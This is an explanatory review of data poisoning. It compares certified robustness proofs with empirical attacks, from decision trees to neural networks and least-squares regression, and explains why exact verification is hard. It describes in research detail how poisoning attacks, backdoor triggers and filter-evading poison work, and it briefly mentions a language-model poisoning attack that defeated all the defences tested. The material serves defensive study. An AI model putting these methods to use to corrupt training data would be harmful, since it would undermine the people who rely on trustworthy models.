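# Certified and empirical robustness to data poisoning: why sound verification is hard to scale beyond small models

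## What do certified and empirical robustness to data poisoning mean?

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. It is possible wherever outsiders supply part of the data, such as through crowdsourcing, public repositories or web scraping. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that 60 US dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets.

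Researchers assess a model's robustness to data poisoning in two ways. They measure empirical robustness by building a poisoned training set, retraining the model on it, and seeing what fails. Certified robustness requires a proof, called a certificate, that no tampering within stated limits could change a given prediction. The two approaches often give very different numbers for the same model.

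### The property

Let T be the training set and L the learner, meaning the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model. L(T) is the trained model, and L(T)(x) is its prediction for an input x. This notation comes from *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019), and it treats training as a deterministic function, so the same data always give the same model. Neural network training isn't naturally deterministic, because it starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order. The usual remedy is to fix both. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) assumes one initialisation and one data order, and its guarantees hold only under that assumption. Strictly speaking, training with another random seed is a different learner.

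The threat model is the statement of what the attacker may change, and by how much. It determines a perturbation set Δ(T), which contains every training set that the threat model allows, given the observed T. The prediction on x is robust if

L(T')(x) = L(T)(x) for every T' in Δ(T).

Drews and his co-authors illustrate this with 13 numbers, each labelled white or black, and a learner that may make a single cut. The best cut is at 10, with seven white and two black numbers at or below it and four black numbers above it. The model therefore classifies the input 5 as white. Now suppose an attacker contributed up to two of the 13 numbers. Whichever two we remove, 10 remains a best place to cut, and the lower side still has at least five white numbers and at most two black ones. The model still classifies 5 as white, so that prediction is robust at a poisoning budget of two.

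Under this definition, robustness does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. If the model gives x a wrong label, and would give it the same label after training on any set in Δ(T), then x is robust. This makes it possible to check robustness for an input without knowing its true label. When labels are available, papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness exists at a given budget.

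The property is also pointwise, meaning it concerns one input at a time. Some older "certified defenses" instead bound average accuracy, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that such a bound guarantees nothing about any particular input. Pointwise certificates can also bound accuracy on a whole test set. If 60% of test inputs are correctly classified and certified at budget five, no attack with five changes can push accuracy on that test set below 60%. But the attacker has to pick one poisoned training set for all the inputs, and the five changes that flip one prediction may not change another, so the worst accuracy an attacker can cause may be well above 60%. For this reason, Sabanayagam and her co-authors compute "collective" certificates, which cover the entire test set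 at once.

### What the attacker may change

In the insertion model, the attacker has added up to n examples to the training set T. For instance, an untrusted supplier may have forged up to ten of a clinic's 1,000 patient records, and nobody knows which. The clean dataset is T without the forged records, so Drews and his co-authors define Δ(T) as the collection of all datasets that result from removing at most n examples from T. If no such removal changes the prediction, the forgeries did not affect it, whichever records they were. This guarantee covers only data already collected, because a dataset that includes later forgeries is not a subset of T.

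A label-flipping attacker changes the labels of up to n training examples but not the examples themselves. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset of handwritten digits. Relabelling two of more than a thousand training images from "0" to "4" is enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a particular test image of a "0" as a "4".

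With bounded feature changes, the attacker may alter up to n examples, but each only slightly. For example, they might shift every pixel in 20 photographs by at most 2% of the brightness range. If the labels don't change, the attack is "clean-label". That restriction is realistic in malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software or another external process assigns the labels, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes.

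Arbitrary substitution is the most permissive of the four. The attacker can replace up to n examples with anything. For example, they could swap five photographs for five images with any content and any labels. Label flips and bounded changes are special cases.

Papers do not always measure budgets in the same unit. Levine and Feizi count insertions and deletions together, so substituting one example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. They certify at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, against nine insertions or deletions, which covers up to four substitutions.

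### What the attacker wants

Untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make the model worse overall. Targeted poisoning aims to change the model's prediction on one or a few inputs. In an example from Gupta and colleagues' paper, a loan applicant tampers with the training data so that the lender's model approves their application. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the first published case, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them, and the trained model then assigned any image with the patch to the class the attackers had chosen.

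Pointwise robustness directly covers targeted attacks, and certified accuracy gives a bound for untargeted ones. Backdoor attacks are harder to cover because the attacker changes the test input x as well as the training set T. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) therefore includes four separate limits in its threat model: how many training examples the attacker may corrupt, and how far their features, their labels, and the test input may each change. Older certificates often don't account for changes to the test input. They can still help against backdoors, but only if the trigger fails on a model trained without poison, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. This assumption is needed because a certificate for the triggered image shows only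 that poisoning did not change its classification, which doesn't help if the trigger already fools the clean model.

### Sound, complete, exact

A verification method takes a training set, a budget and an input, and tries to establish that the input is robust. The method is sound if it returns "robust" only for robust inputs, complete if it returns "robust" for all of them, and exact if it is both sound and complete. Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to get, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "robust" is complete. Retraining on every set in Δ(T) would be exact, but there are nearly always far too many sets, so most practical methods are sound but not complete.

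Whether a certification method is sound depends on which learner it is meant to certify. The k-nearest-neighbours algorithm classifies an input by majority vote among the K closest training examples, and in practice the software chooses K by testing different values on the training set. A poisoned example far from the input can therefore change the prediction by changing K, for example from 3 to 5. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call an earlier certification method unsound because it treated K as fixed. That objection would not apply if the learner did use a fixed K.

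The same authors built a tool with three possible outputs: certified, falsified (with a training set that changes the prediction as evidence) and unknown. Their experiments show that when a sound but incomplete method returns "unknown", the input may not be robust, or the method may be too weak to prove that it is. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 150, a certifier from earlier work left 64% of test inputs undecided. The new tool falsified 64% and certified the rest, so the undecided inputs were not robust at that budget. On Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, the earlier certifier left four of 15 inputs undecided at a budget of three. The new tool certified two of those four, falsified one and left one undecided.

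The literature uses "verification" and "certification" inconsistently. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin et al., 2025) uses "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete. Drews et al. call their tool verification, although they state that it is incomplete. Sosnin, Knapp et al. (2026) use "exact certification" in their title for a method that *Abstract Gradient Training* would classify as verification. Readers therefore have to check which of the two properties a paper establishes, whichever term it uses.

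### The certificate, the true tolerance and the attack

Fix a learner, a training set, a kind of tampering and an input x. The true tolerance r(x) is the largest budget at which x is robust. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, define it this way for label flips. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one allows, so x is robust at every budget up to r(x) and at none above it. If a sound method certifies x at budget c, then r(x) is at least c. If an attacker changes the prediction with a changes, then r(x) is below a. Together:

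c ≤ r(x) < a

Suppose a certifier proves that a prediction withstands any 5 changes to the training data, and an attacker alters the prediction with 40. The true tolerance is then between 5 and 39 changes, and it is unknown whether the prediction is safe against 6 to 39. A new attack that succeeds with 12 changes would narrow the range to between 5 and 11, and a better proof would raise the lower end. Failed attempts don't narrow the range, because an attacker who fails with 30 changes may have searched badly, and a certifier that fails at 6 may have approximated too coarsely. The tolerance is known exactly only when the smallest successful attack uses one more change than the certifier has proved safe. Sosnin and colleagues' 2026 method achieves this by solving one optimisation problem whose optimum gives both the worst possible attack and a guarantee that no other attack is worse, though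 so far only for small models.

The certified and empirical numbers have to refer to the same learner and the same input. Their threat models may differ, but only if the certificate's is broader than the attack's. Since a label flip is a kind of substitution, a certificate against five arbitrary substitutions also covers five label flips, and an attack that works with 40 flips is also an attack with 40 substitutions. The reverse inferences fail. For example, a certificate against label flips doesn't cover attacks that use new images. The attacker's knowledge matters less, because these certificates normally assume full knowledge of the training process, and an attack that succeeds with less knowledge still counts.

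Gupta and colleagues bound a closely related quantity, the smallest number of training labels that must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and also puts the test input in the attacker's chosen class. This number is one more than the tolerance in the sense above. On Census Income, with 80,136 training examples, their lower bound averages 87 and their upper bound 2,542, a factor of 29. The average overstates the typical lower bound, which is zero for the median test input. These bounds describe linear classifiers as a family, not one particular learner. When the team retrained classifiers on the poisoned labels for this dataset, the target received the desired class only about a third of the time. The lower bound also doesn't certify any one learner, since a learner that tolerates errors on its training data might change its prediction after fewer flips.

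### An existing learner or a new one

So far L has been whatever procedure the user already had. Drews and his co-authors analyse a standard way of growing decision trees, and *Abstract Gradient Training* analyses ordinary gradient-based training. The other option is to replace L with a learner whose tolerance to poisoning is easy to bound. Levine and Feizi train many models on disjoint parts of the data and take a vote, so one inserted or deleted example can affect only one model's vote. Rose and Oprea average predictions over randomly subsampled and noised copies of the data.

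A certificate of this second kind applies only to the new learner. A proof about the vote of a thousand small networks gives no guarantee for a single network trained on all the data, and the ensemble's higher certified accuracy does not show that the single network is more fragile. The same inequality applies to the new learner, so its certificate can also understate its true tolerance. The standard certificate for a vote assumes that one flipped label is always enough to change a voter's prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues computed how many flips each voter withstands, and in many cases could certify an ensemble against more label flips without changing its training.

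## What does an attack show about a model's robustness, and what can it not show?

An attack searches for a training set, among those the threat model allows, that makes the trained model fail. If it succeeds on an input, it puts an upper limit on how much poisoning the model can tolerate on that input. How close this limit is to the true tolerance depends on how good the search was, which is usually hard to tell from the result.

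### Poisoning as a search problem

Suppose an attacker may add a few examples P to a clean training set C and wants the model to do badly on some test data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise L(θ*; test data) over P, where θ* minimises L(θ; C ∪ P)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. The attacker solves the outer problem, and the inner problem is ordinary training. The poisoned examples affect the test loss only through the trained parameters, so evaluating a candidate P requires training a model on it, or at least estimating the result. Such "bilevel" problems are generally intractable to solve exactly, so practical attacks use approximations.

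If the model is differentiable, the usual approximation is to follow a gradient. The attacker starts with poisoned examples, such as copies of real ones with the wrong labels, and trains the model. They estimate how a small change to each poisoned example's features would change the trained parameters, and how that would affect the test loss. They move the examples in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any that leave the permitted range, retrain and repeat. This doesn't work directly for labels, which can't move gradually, so Koh and his co-authors fix them at the start. Gradients can still help an attacker choose which labels to flip. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker picks the flips that best steer the model's training updates off course, and flipping 5% of the labels is enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

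Gradient search can get stuck on a set of poisoned examples that no small change would make more harmful, even though a very different set would be. It can also be slow. On Enron, a spam dataset with 4,137 training emails, Koh's team needed 286 minutes to reach a test error of 17% with a gradient attack. The team also tried an attack that first chooses bad parameters and then looks for poisoned examples that would make training produce them. It reached the same error in 27 seconds, on weaker hardware.

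### Timber, a greedy attack on decision trees

Decision trees have no gradient for an attack to follow. A tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, such as whether some feature is at most 10, and the training algorithm picks each test for how well it separates the classes. A small change to the training data usually doesn't affect which test is picked, but once a change is just large enough for another test to score better, the tree switches abruptly to that test.

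In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) present what they describe as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings. Timber only flips labels, so the attacker must choose which k of the n training labels to flip. Trying every choice is infeasible because there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick 10 labels out of 1,000, and testing them all at a billion retrainings per second would take more than eight million years.

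A greedy attacker picks the flips one at a time. They flip one label, retrain, record the accuracy, restore the label and go on to the next. After trying all n examples, they keep the flip that lowered accuracy the most and repeat the process. Choosing k flips this way requires training n × k trees, or 10,000 in the example above. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, it is 2.5 million.

Timber makes the same choices as this greedy search but avoids most of the retraining. The questions near the top of a tree depend on many examples, so a single flip rarely changes them. In one illustration with 1,000 training examples, a flip leaves the first question unchanged but may alter a later one that only 400 examples reach. Timber then retrains only the part of the tree from that question down.

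Timber records at each question which examples are "stable", meaning that flipping their labels would not change the question. These records make it possible to tell in advance which part a flip could affect. Finding the stable examples takes little computation because a question's score depends only on how many positive and negative examples fall on each side. For any question there are only four kinds of flip (a positive or negative example, on the left or right), so four extra scores cover every example.

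A faster variant with early stopping starts with the examples that need the least retraining and accepts the first flip that causes any loss of accuracy.

Calzavara and colleagues tested both on random forests, which are groups of trees that vote. They tried forests of 2 to 15 trees with a maximum depth of 2 to 25, and attacked the one that did best on clean data. The largest attacks flipped 10% of the training labels. On Musk2, which has 6,598 descriptions of molecules, the plain greedy search had not finished at the ten-hour limit, while Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes and its early-stopping variant took 29 minutes. On Spambase, a spam dataset, the plain search took 6 hours 55 minutes, Timber 3 hours 7 minutes and the early-stopping variant 15 minutes. Timber was only slightly faster than the plain search on Wine (2 hours 59 minutes against 3 hours 21 minutes), and slightly slower on 569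 breast-cancer records.

The table gives the damage as F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model labels positive. The last two columns show the score when the defender applies a defence to the data that Timber poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean data | Timber | Early stopping | Timber, with relabelling | Timber, with bagging |
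|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The relabelling defence gives a training example the label of its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree. Bagging trains up to 40 models on small subsets of the data and takes a vote. Averaged over both attacks and all four datasets, each defence recovered 0.15 of F1 and left the model about 0.16 below its clean score. The test conditions favoured the defender, because Calzavara and colleagues tuned each defence for the best result and the attacker chose the flips to hurt the undefended forest, without accounting for either defence.

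On Musk2, the attacker flips only positive labels, which make up about 15% of the dataset. Flipping 10% of all labels is therefore a much heavier attack than it sounds, because it flips roughly two thirds of the positive ones.

### What a successful attack establishes

A successful attack produces a specific training set, so anyone with the same learner can check the result by retraining once, however crude the search was. On Musk2, Timber flipped about 528 of the roughly 5,280 training labels and lowered accuracy from 96% to 88%, so predictions must have changed on at least 8% of the test inputs. If the clean and poisoned forests used the same random seed, each of those inputs has a true tolerance below 528 flips. The tolerance could be far lower, because Timber is designed to reduce overall accuracy, not to find the fewest flips that would change any one prediction.

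Attacks also apply to a wide range of models, because the attacker only needs to be able to retrain the model, or a good stand-in for it, and doesn't have to prove anything about how training works. Each trial takes more compute on a larger model, so the attacker can run fewer of them, but a successful attack is as conclusive as on a small model.

A successful attack shows a weakness only in the learner that the attacker tested. Koh and colleagues designed poison for one training procedure, then trained with a different loss function or with a single pass over the data. The poison remained effective against four of the five defences they studied, but the fifth, which removes examples that the model fits badly, now prevented much of the damage.

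### Why a failed attack proves so little

On Musk2, the early-stopping variant lowered F1 to 0.34, while the full greedy search lowered it only to 0.39 with the same number of flips. The full search tries every example in every round, yet it missed a set of flips that lowers F1 further. Comparing the two by F1 is a little unfair to the full search, because both versions try to lower accuracy, and they tied at 88% on that measure. There is also no reason to think that 0.34 is the worst possible F1. The best of the simpler attacks in the same experiment, which uses no knowledge of the training process, lowered F1 only to 0.49. Someone who had tested the forest with that attack alone would have thought it considerably more robust than it is.

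A greedy search can miss an attack that needs more than one flip. Suppose five positive and two negative training examples end up in the same leaf of a tree, so the leaf predicts "positive". Flipping one positive label makes it four against three, and the prediction stays the same. Flipping a second makes it three against four, and the prediction changes. If the questions above the leaf don't change, the first flip has no benefit on its own, so a search that judges one flip at a time may never get to the second.

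Gradient attacks can fall short by even more. Koh and colleagues tried theirs on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data, and it raised the test error by 7.5 percentage points. An earlier attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which used a more specialised optimisation method, had raised it by 39 points with the same amount of poisoned data. Koh's team could not say whether they had tuned their attack poorly or whether gradient search works badly with so much poisoned data.

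With only 3% poison, the gradient attack had almost no effect on these digits. There is good reason to take this failure as a sign of robustness, because Steinhardt and colleagues had already proved separately that no attack of that size could raise the error much if the defender used two particular filters.

### Filters that looked safe

A common defence is to remove suspicious examples before training. Koh and colleagues studied five such filters. Two measure how far an example lies from the centre of its class, either in all directions or only along the line between the two class centres. The other three measure how far an example is from its nearest neighbours, how badly it fits the main patterns in the data, and how badly a model trained on all the data fits it. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class.

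None of the existing attacks the team tested got past these filters, so a defender who had tested the filters against only those attacks would have had good reason to be confident. The team then designed three attacks to evade the filters. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised a linear classifier's test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used. The attacker's knowledge in these experiments includes the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure.

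The attacks work because the poisoned examples are coordinated. Several strange examples placed close together look normal to some filters because they are one another's neighbours, whereas an isolated one would stand out. To evade the remaining filters, the attacker adds the rule for removing examples to the optimisation as a constraint. On Enron, the older version of one of the three attacks reached an error of only 10% against the filter for badly fitted examples, while the improved version reached about 24% against the same filter. Koh and colleagues warn that testing a defence only against basic attacks may give "a false sense of security".

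Later work has mostly supported them. *SAGE* (2026) cites Meta-Sift, which compared five criteria for picking clean images out of poisoned data. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. Some researchers now attack their own defences. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a filter that caught 90.4% of poisoned examples in ordinary tests but 73.8% when the attacker designed the poison to evade it. A second check, on the trained model, still flagged every poisoned model. For language models, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

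The damage from the same poisoning attacks can vary widely between datasets, so a successful attack on one model doesn't show that some attack will eventually break every model. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the strongest attacks on linear classifiers with 3% poison and no filter. The four attacks did about equally well on most datasets, but the error rose by more than 30 points on Enron, by about nine on a set of dog and fish images, and by less than four on some pairs of handwritten digits.

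Four attacks that fail in the same way might share a weakness, so Suya and colleagues asked whether the digits are inherently robust or "just resilient to current attacks". For simple bell-shaped data, they worked out what the best possible attack would do. They proved that linear classifiers can resist it if the classes are far apart and tightly clustered, and if the attacker has little freedom in placing the poison. These properties also largely explain the differences between the real datasets.

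### Tests that use random poison

Many empirical studies flip labels at random rather than searching for harmful changes. Their results measure a learner's robustness to noise but are only weak evidence of its robustness to an attacker.

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped up to 20% of the labels at random in two sets of small images. Their random forests never lost more than 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, while linear support vector machines (SVMs) lost up to 6.6. The forests' robustness to label flips did not extend to a backdoor attack. When the same researchers planted a backdoor with a small white square as the trigger, the forests put more than 99% of test images with the square in the class the attacker wanted. The ranking under label flips doesn't hold on every task either, since *Robustness of Selected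 Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) finds a random forest less robust than an SVM on a different one.

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested a defence by flipping labels at random. Like Levine and Feizi, they train models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, but their models are random forests. They divide the data using a hash, a number that looks random but is fully determined by the example's features. The study measured accuracy, not certified accuracy, with 3 to 21 forests and 10% to 35% of the labels flipped.

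On a balanced version of Musk2 with 35% of labels flipped, a single forest lost 22.4 points of accuracy and an ensemble of 21 lost 6.8. On Spambase, the single forest lost 17.4 points and the ensemble lost nothing. However, the defence lowers accuracy on clean data, because each forest trains on only a fraction of it. Without poisoning, going from one forest to 21 lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.2% on Musk2 and from 94.9% to 90.1% on Spambase. Corrupting features at random hardly affected even the single forest, so in that case the ensemble only lowered accuracy.

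Anisetti and colleagues conclude that the ensemble gives adequate protection against untargeted label flipping. That is reasonable for the unskilled attacker they have in mind, but a stronger attacker can do much more damage with fewer flips. On Spambase, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered their single forest's score by 3.2 points, whereas Timber lowered a forest's score by 13 points with the same share of flips, though the two teams prepared the data differently. Neither team ran a Timber-style search against the hash-partitioned ensemble. The nearest evidence comes from Calzavara and colleagues, who tested a bagging defence that also uses hashing to divide the data among voting models. On Musk2, it raised F1 from 0.39 to only 0.50 against flips chosen to attack a different model.

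## Why can a verifier not simply check every possible training set?

After an attack fails, some untried training set might still change the prediction. Trying every possible training set would show whether any does. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes this as a valid certificate for any deterministic learner. The verifier removes every possible group of up to n examples, retrains each time, and checks that the prediction stays the same. If training is random, the verifier must repeat this for every random seed. The method does not require understanding how the learner works, but it is only feasible for very small problems.

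### Counting the training sets

In the insertion model, the verifier has to consider removing every group of n or fewer of the |T| training examples. There are (|T| choose i) ways to remove exactly i examples, which gives a total of

|Δ(T)| = (|T| choose 0) + (|T| choose 1) + … + (|T| choose n)

For the 13 black and white numbers from earlier and a budget of two, there is one way to remove nothing, 13 ways to remove one number and 78 ways to remove two. A computer can check these 92 training sets almost instantly. Drews and colleagues tested their verifier for decision trees on the 13,007 examples in the table, which are images of handwritten ones and sevens.

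| Training examples | Budget n | Possible training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 10^23 |
| 13,007 | 50 | about 10^141 |
| 13,007 | 64 | about 10^174 |
| 13,007 | 192 | about 10^432 |

Faster computers hardly help. On the digit images, raising the budget from 50 forged images to 51 multiplies the number of possible training sets by about 254, so a machine would have to be about 254 times as fast to check them all in the same time.

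With two classes, the same formula counts the ways to flip up to n labels. Replacing examples allows far more training sets. Each digit image has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are about 10^1888 possible images, and replacing one training image allows more training sets than removing 192. If the features are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible training sets, even when the attacker can change each value only slightly.

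Verification can be easy even when the number of possible training sets is huge. For example, a learner might ignore the input and always predict the most common training label. With 700 examples labeled white and 300 labeled black, removing any ten leaves at least 690 white and at most 300 black. One subtraction therefore shows that the prediction stays white, which replaces 10^23 retrainings. Verification is hard when no such shortcut is known, and shortcuts are difficult to find for the learners people actually use.

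### A changed input and a changed training set

Verification against changed test inputs is a more mature field, and it is simpler because the model stays fixed. It is easy for a single trained decision tree because each leaf covers a known range of inputs, so the verifier only has to list the leaves that the altered input could reach. Poisoning can change the questions in the tree, so the verifier has no fixed list of leaves to check.

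In a neural network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The common ReLU neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. At test time the weights are known, so the sum is linear in the unknown input. But which ReLUs are on (positive) and which are off also depends on that input. Once the verifier fixes a pattern of on and off, the whole problem is linear, and standard solvers handle it well.

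During training the weights are unknown too, because they depend on the poisoned data. The network multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, and computing the gradient multiplies unknowns again. The effect already appears in a model with one weight, which predicts w·x and learns by gradient descent on the squared error with learning rate α. Its first two training steps are

w₁ = w₀ − 2α(w₀x₁ − y₁)x₁

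w₂ = w₁ − 2α(w₁x₂ − y₂)x₂

Substituting the first line into the second gives the term 4α²w₀x₁²x₂². If the attacker can alter both examples, the weight after two steps is a fourth-degree polynomial in the unknowns, and each further step on a new example raises the degree by two. A test-time verifier for the same model would only have to handle w·x, where w is known.

The problem also grows with the amount of training. The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 needs a separate on/off variable for every ReLU each time a training example is used. A network with 300 ReLUs has 300 such variables at test time, but training it with ten passes over 1,000 examples would create three million.

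A verifier can avoid the products by keeping only a simple description of the possible weights, such as a range for each one, and updating it after every step. *Abstract Gradient Training*, the 2025 framework by Sosnin and colleagues, works this way. Each update must account for changes to the current batch of data and for every weight that earlier changes could have produced, so any overestimate in one step carries over into the next.

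Suppose earlier poisoning has left a weight w somewhere between 1 and 2, and each remaining training step subtracts 0.1w from it. After one step, the true range is 0.9 to 1.8. A verifier that treats w and the subtracted amount as independent has to allow for anything from 0.8 (1 − 0.2) to 1.9 (2 − 0.1). With every step, the true range narrows by 10% and the computed range widens by 10%, so after 50 steps their widths are about 0.005 and 117. Real networks have the same problem. Mohgaonkar and colleagues write that such bounds on the weights can become vacuous within a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes.

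### Hardness theorems

Complexity theory can help assess whether there is a much faster method than checking every training set. A problem is in the class NP if a "yes" answer always has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

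For removals and label flips, deciding whether a successful attack exists is an NP problem if the learner is deterministic and trains in polynomial time, because a verifier can check any proposed poisoned training set by retraining once. Robustness means that no such attack exists, and there may be no short proof of that.

The best-known hardness theorem in this area concerns test-time verification. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a trained ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A robustness check has this form, with constraints that keep the input close to x and require another class to score higher.

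The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". The network takes a 0 or 1 for each variable. For each clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. It adds up the results, so the output can equal the number of clauses only if some choice of values satisfies them all.

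In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove a similar result for models that add up the outputs of many trees. Deciding whether any input gives a positive total is NP-complete. They turn each of m clauses into a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false, so a single false clause makes the total negative.

Both theorems are about a trained model and an unknown input, so they don't show that poisoning is hard to verify when the test input is fixed. They are relevant to backdoor certificates that also allow changes to the test input, because with a poisoning budget of zero, producing such a certificate means solving the test-time problem.

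Gupta and colleagues bound the smallest number of label flips that would let some linear classifier fit all the labels and predict the class the attacker wants. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a threshold κ is NP-complete. Their proof is a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point and each link becomes a training example, and the attacker has to flip the labels of points that together touch every link.

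Their construction needs a small repair because it works only for classifiers without a constant term, while their definition allows one. Setting every weight to 9 and the constant to −10 fits all the original labels and gives the attacker the desired class without any flips. Adding κ copies of an all-zero example with a positive label rules this out, and the theorem holds as stated. Like their bounds, the theorem covers linear classifiers as a family.

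*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification* shows that certifying a regression ensemble is NP-hard if its members share training data, because one poisoned example can then affect several members.

Nobody appears to have published a proof that verifying robustness to poisoning is hard for greedy decision-tree learning or gradient training. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) note that mixed-integer programming, the type of optimisation they use, is NP-hard in general. This doesn't show that verification is hard, because easy problems can also be written as mixed-integer programs.

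Sabanayagam and her co-authors computed certificates against label flips for infinitely wide neural networks using a mixed-integer program that was practical only for a few hundred training examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues then showed that under certain conditions the same certificate can be computed in polynomial time, and they applied their method to standard image datasets. A faster exact method may likewise exist for ordinary trees or networks.

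### Least-squares regression

For linear regression, the theory includes both an exact algorithm and a limit on how fast any exact algorithm can be. This common learner fits a weighted sum of d features to N data points by minimising the squared error. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) ask how many data points one would have to remove to bring a chosen coefficient, such as the estimated effect of education on income, to zero. They are concerned with unreliable science rather than attackers, and cite earlier work that overturned the conclusions of several economics studies by dropping less than 1% of the data.

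The question is still the same as in the insertion model. A change of coordinates can turn the predicted value for an input x into a coefficient, so an algorithm that determines whether one can change sign also works for the other.

Moitra and Rohatgi allow fractional removal, in which a data point can count for, say, 0.4 of its usual weight. This can only make the attacker's task easier, so any lower bound they prove also holds when points must be removed whole. Their exact algorithm decides whether removing a total weight of k is enough in time N^O(d³), where the exponent grows at most in proportion to d³. For fixed d, this is polynomial in N, whereas trying every subset takes about 2^N steps.

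Because the model has few coefficients, the algorithm can go through rankings of the data points instead of all the subsets. For a given candidate model, the best points to remove depend only on how the points rank on a certain score. The scores depend on 2d − 1 unknown numbers, so only N^O(d) of the N! conceivable rankings can occur.

The lower bound relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the hypothesis is true, no exact algorithm runs in time N^o(d), so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. With 506 data points, N^d is about 256,000 for two features and 10^35 for 13. The lower bound does not apply to approximate answers. Moitra and Rohatgi also give an algorithm whose error is a small fraction of N and whose running time is about N^(d+O(1)), provided few data points lie almost exactly on any one candidate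 fit.

They tested modified versions of their approximate algorithms on house prices in 506 Boston census tracts. All 13 features were too many to use at once, so they ran a regression on each of the 156 ordered pairs. In 116 of these, their upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other. Some effects vanished when fewer than ten tracts were removed, while others remained even after more than half the data was removed.

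A greedy search did much worse on some pairs. It had to remove 90% of the data to cancel the effect of large-lot zoning on house prices, controlling for crime. Moitra and Rohatgi's method needed to remove 27%, and their lower bound showed that any method must remove at least 8%.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-completeness implies that some instances are hard, assuming P ≠ NP, but typical instances may be easier. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300, or about 10^90, on/off patterns. The solver could rule out most of these without examining them one by one. For one network and one input, it took 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in each feature, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Kantchelian and colleagues also proved a hardness theorem, but report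 acceptable running times for all the common tree models they tried.

Sound approximations are also possible even though the exact problem is hard. Gupta and colleagues get their lower bound by splitting the training set into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. A classifier that fits the flipped labels on the whole set also fits them on each part, so the sum can't exceed the true number of flips. But the sum can be far lower, because each part can have its own classifier. This helps explain the wide gap between their bounds on the Census Income data.

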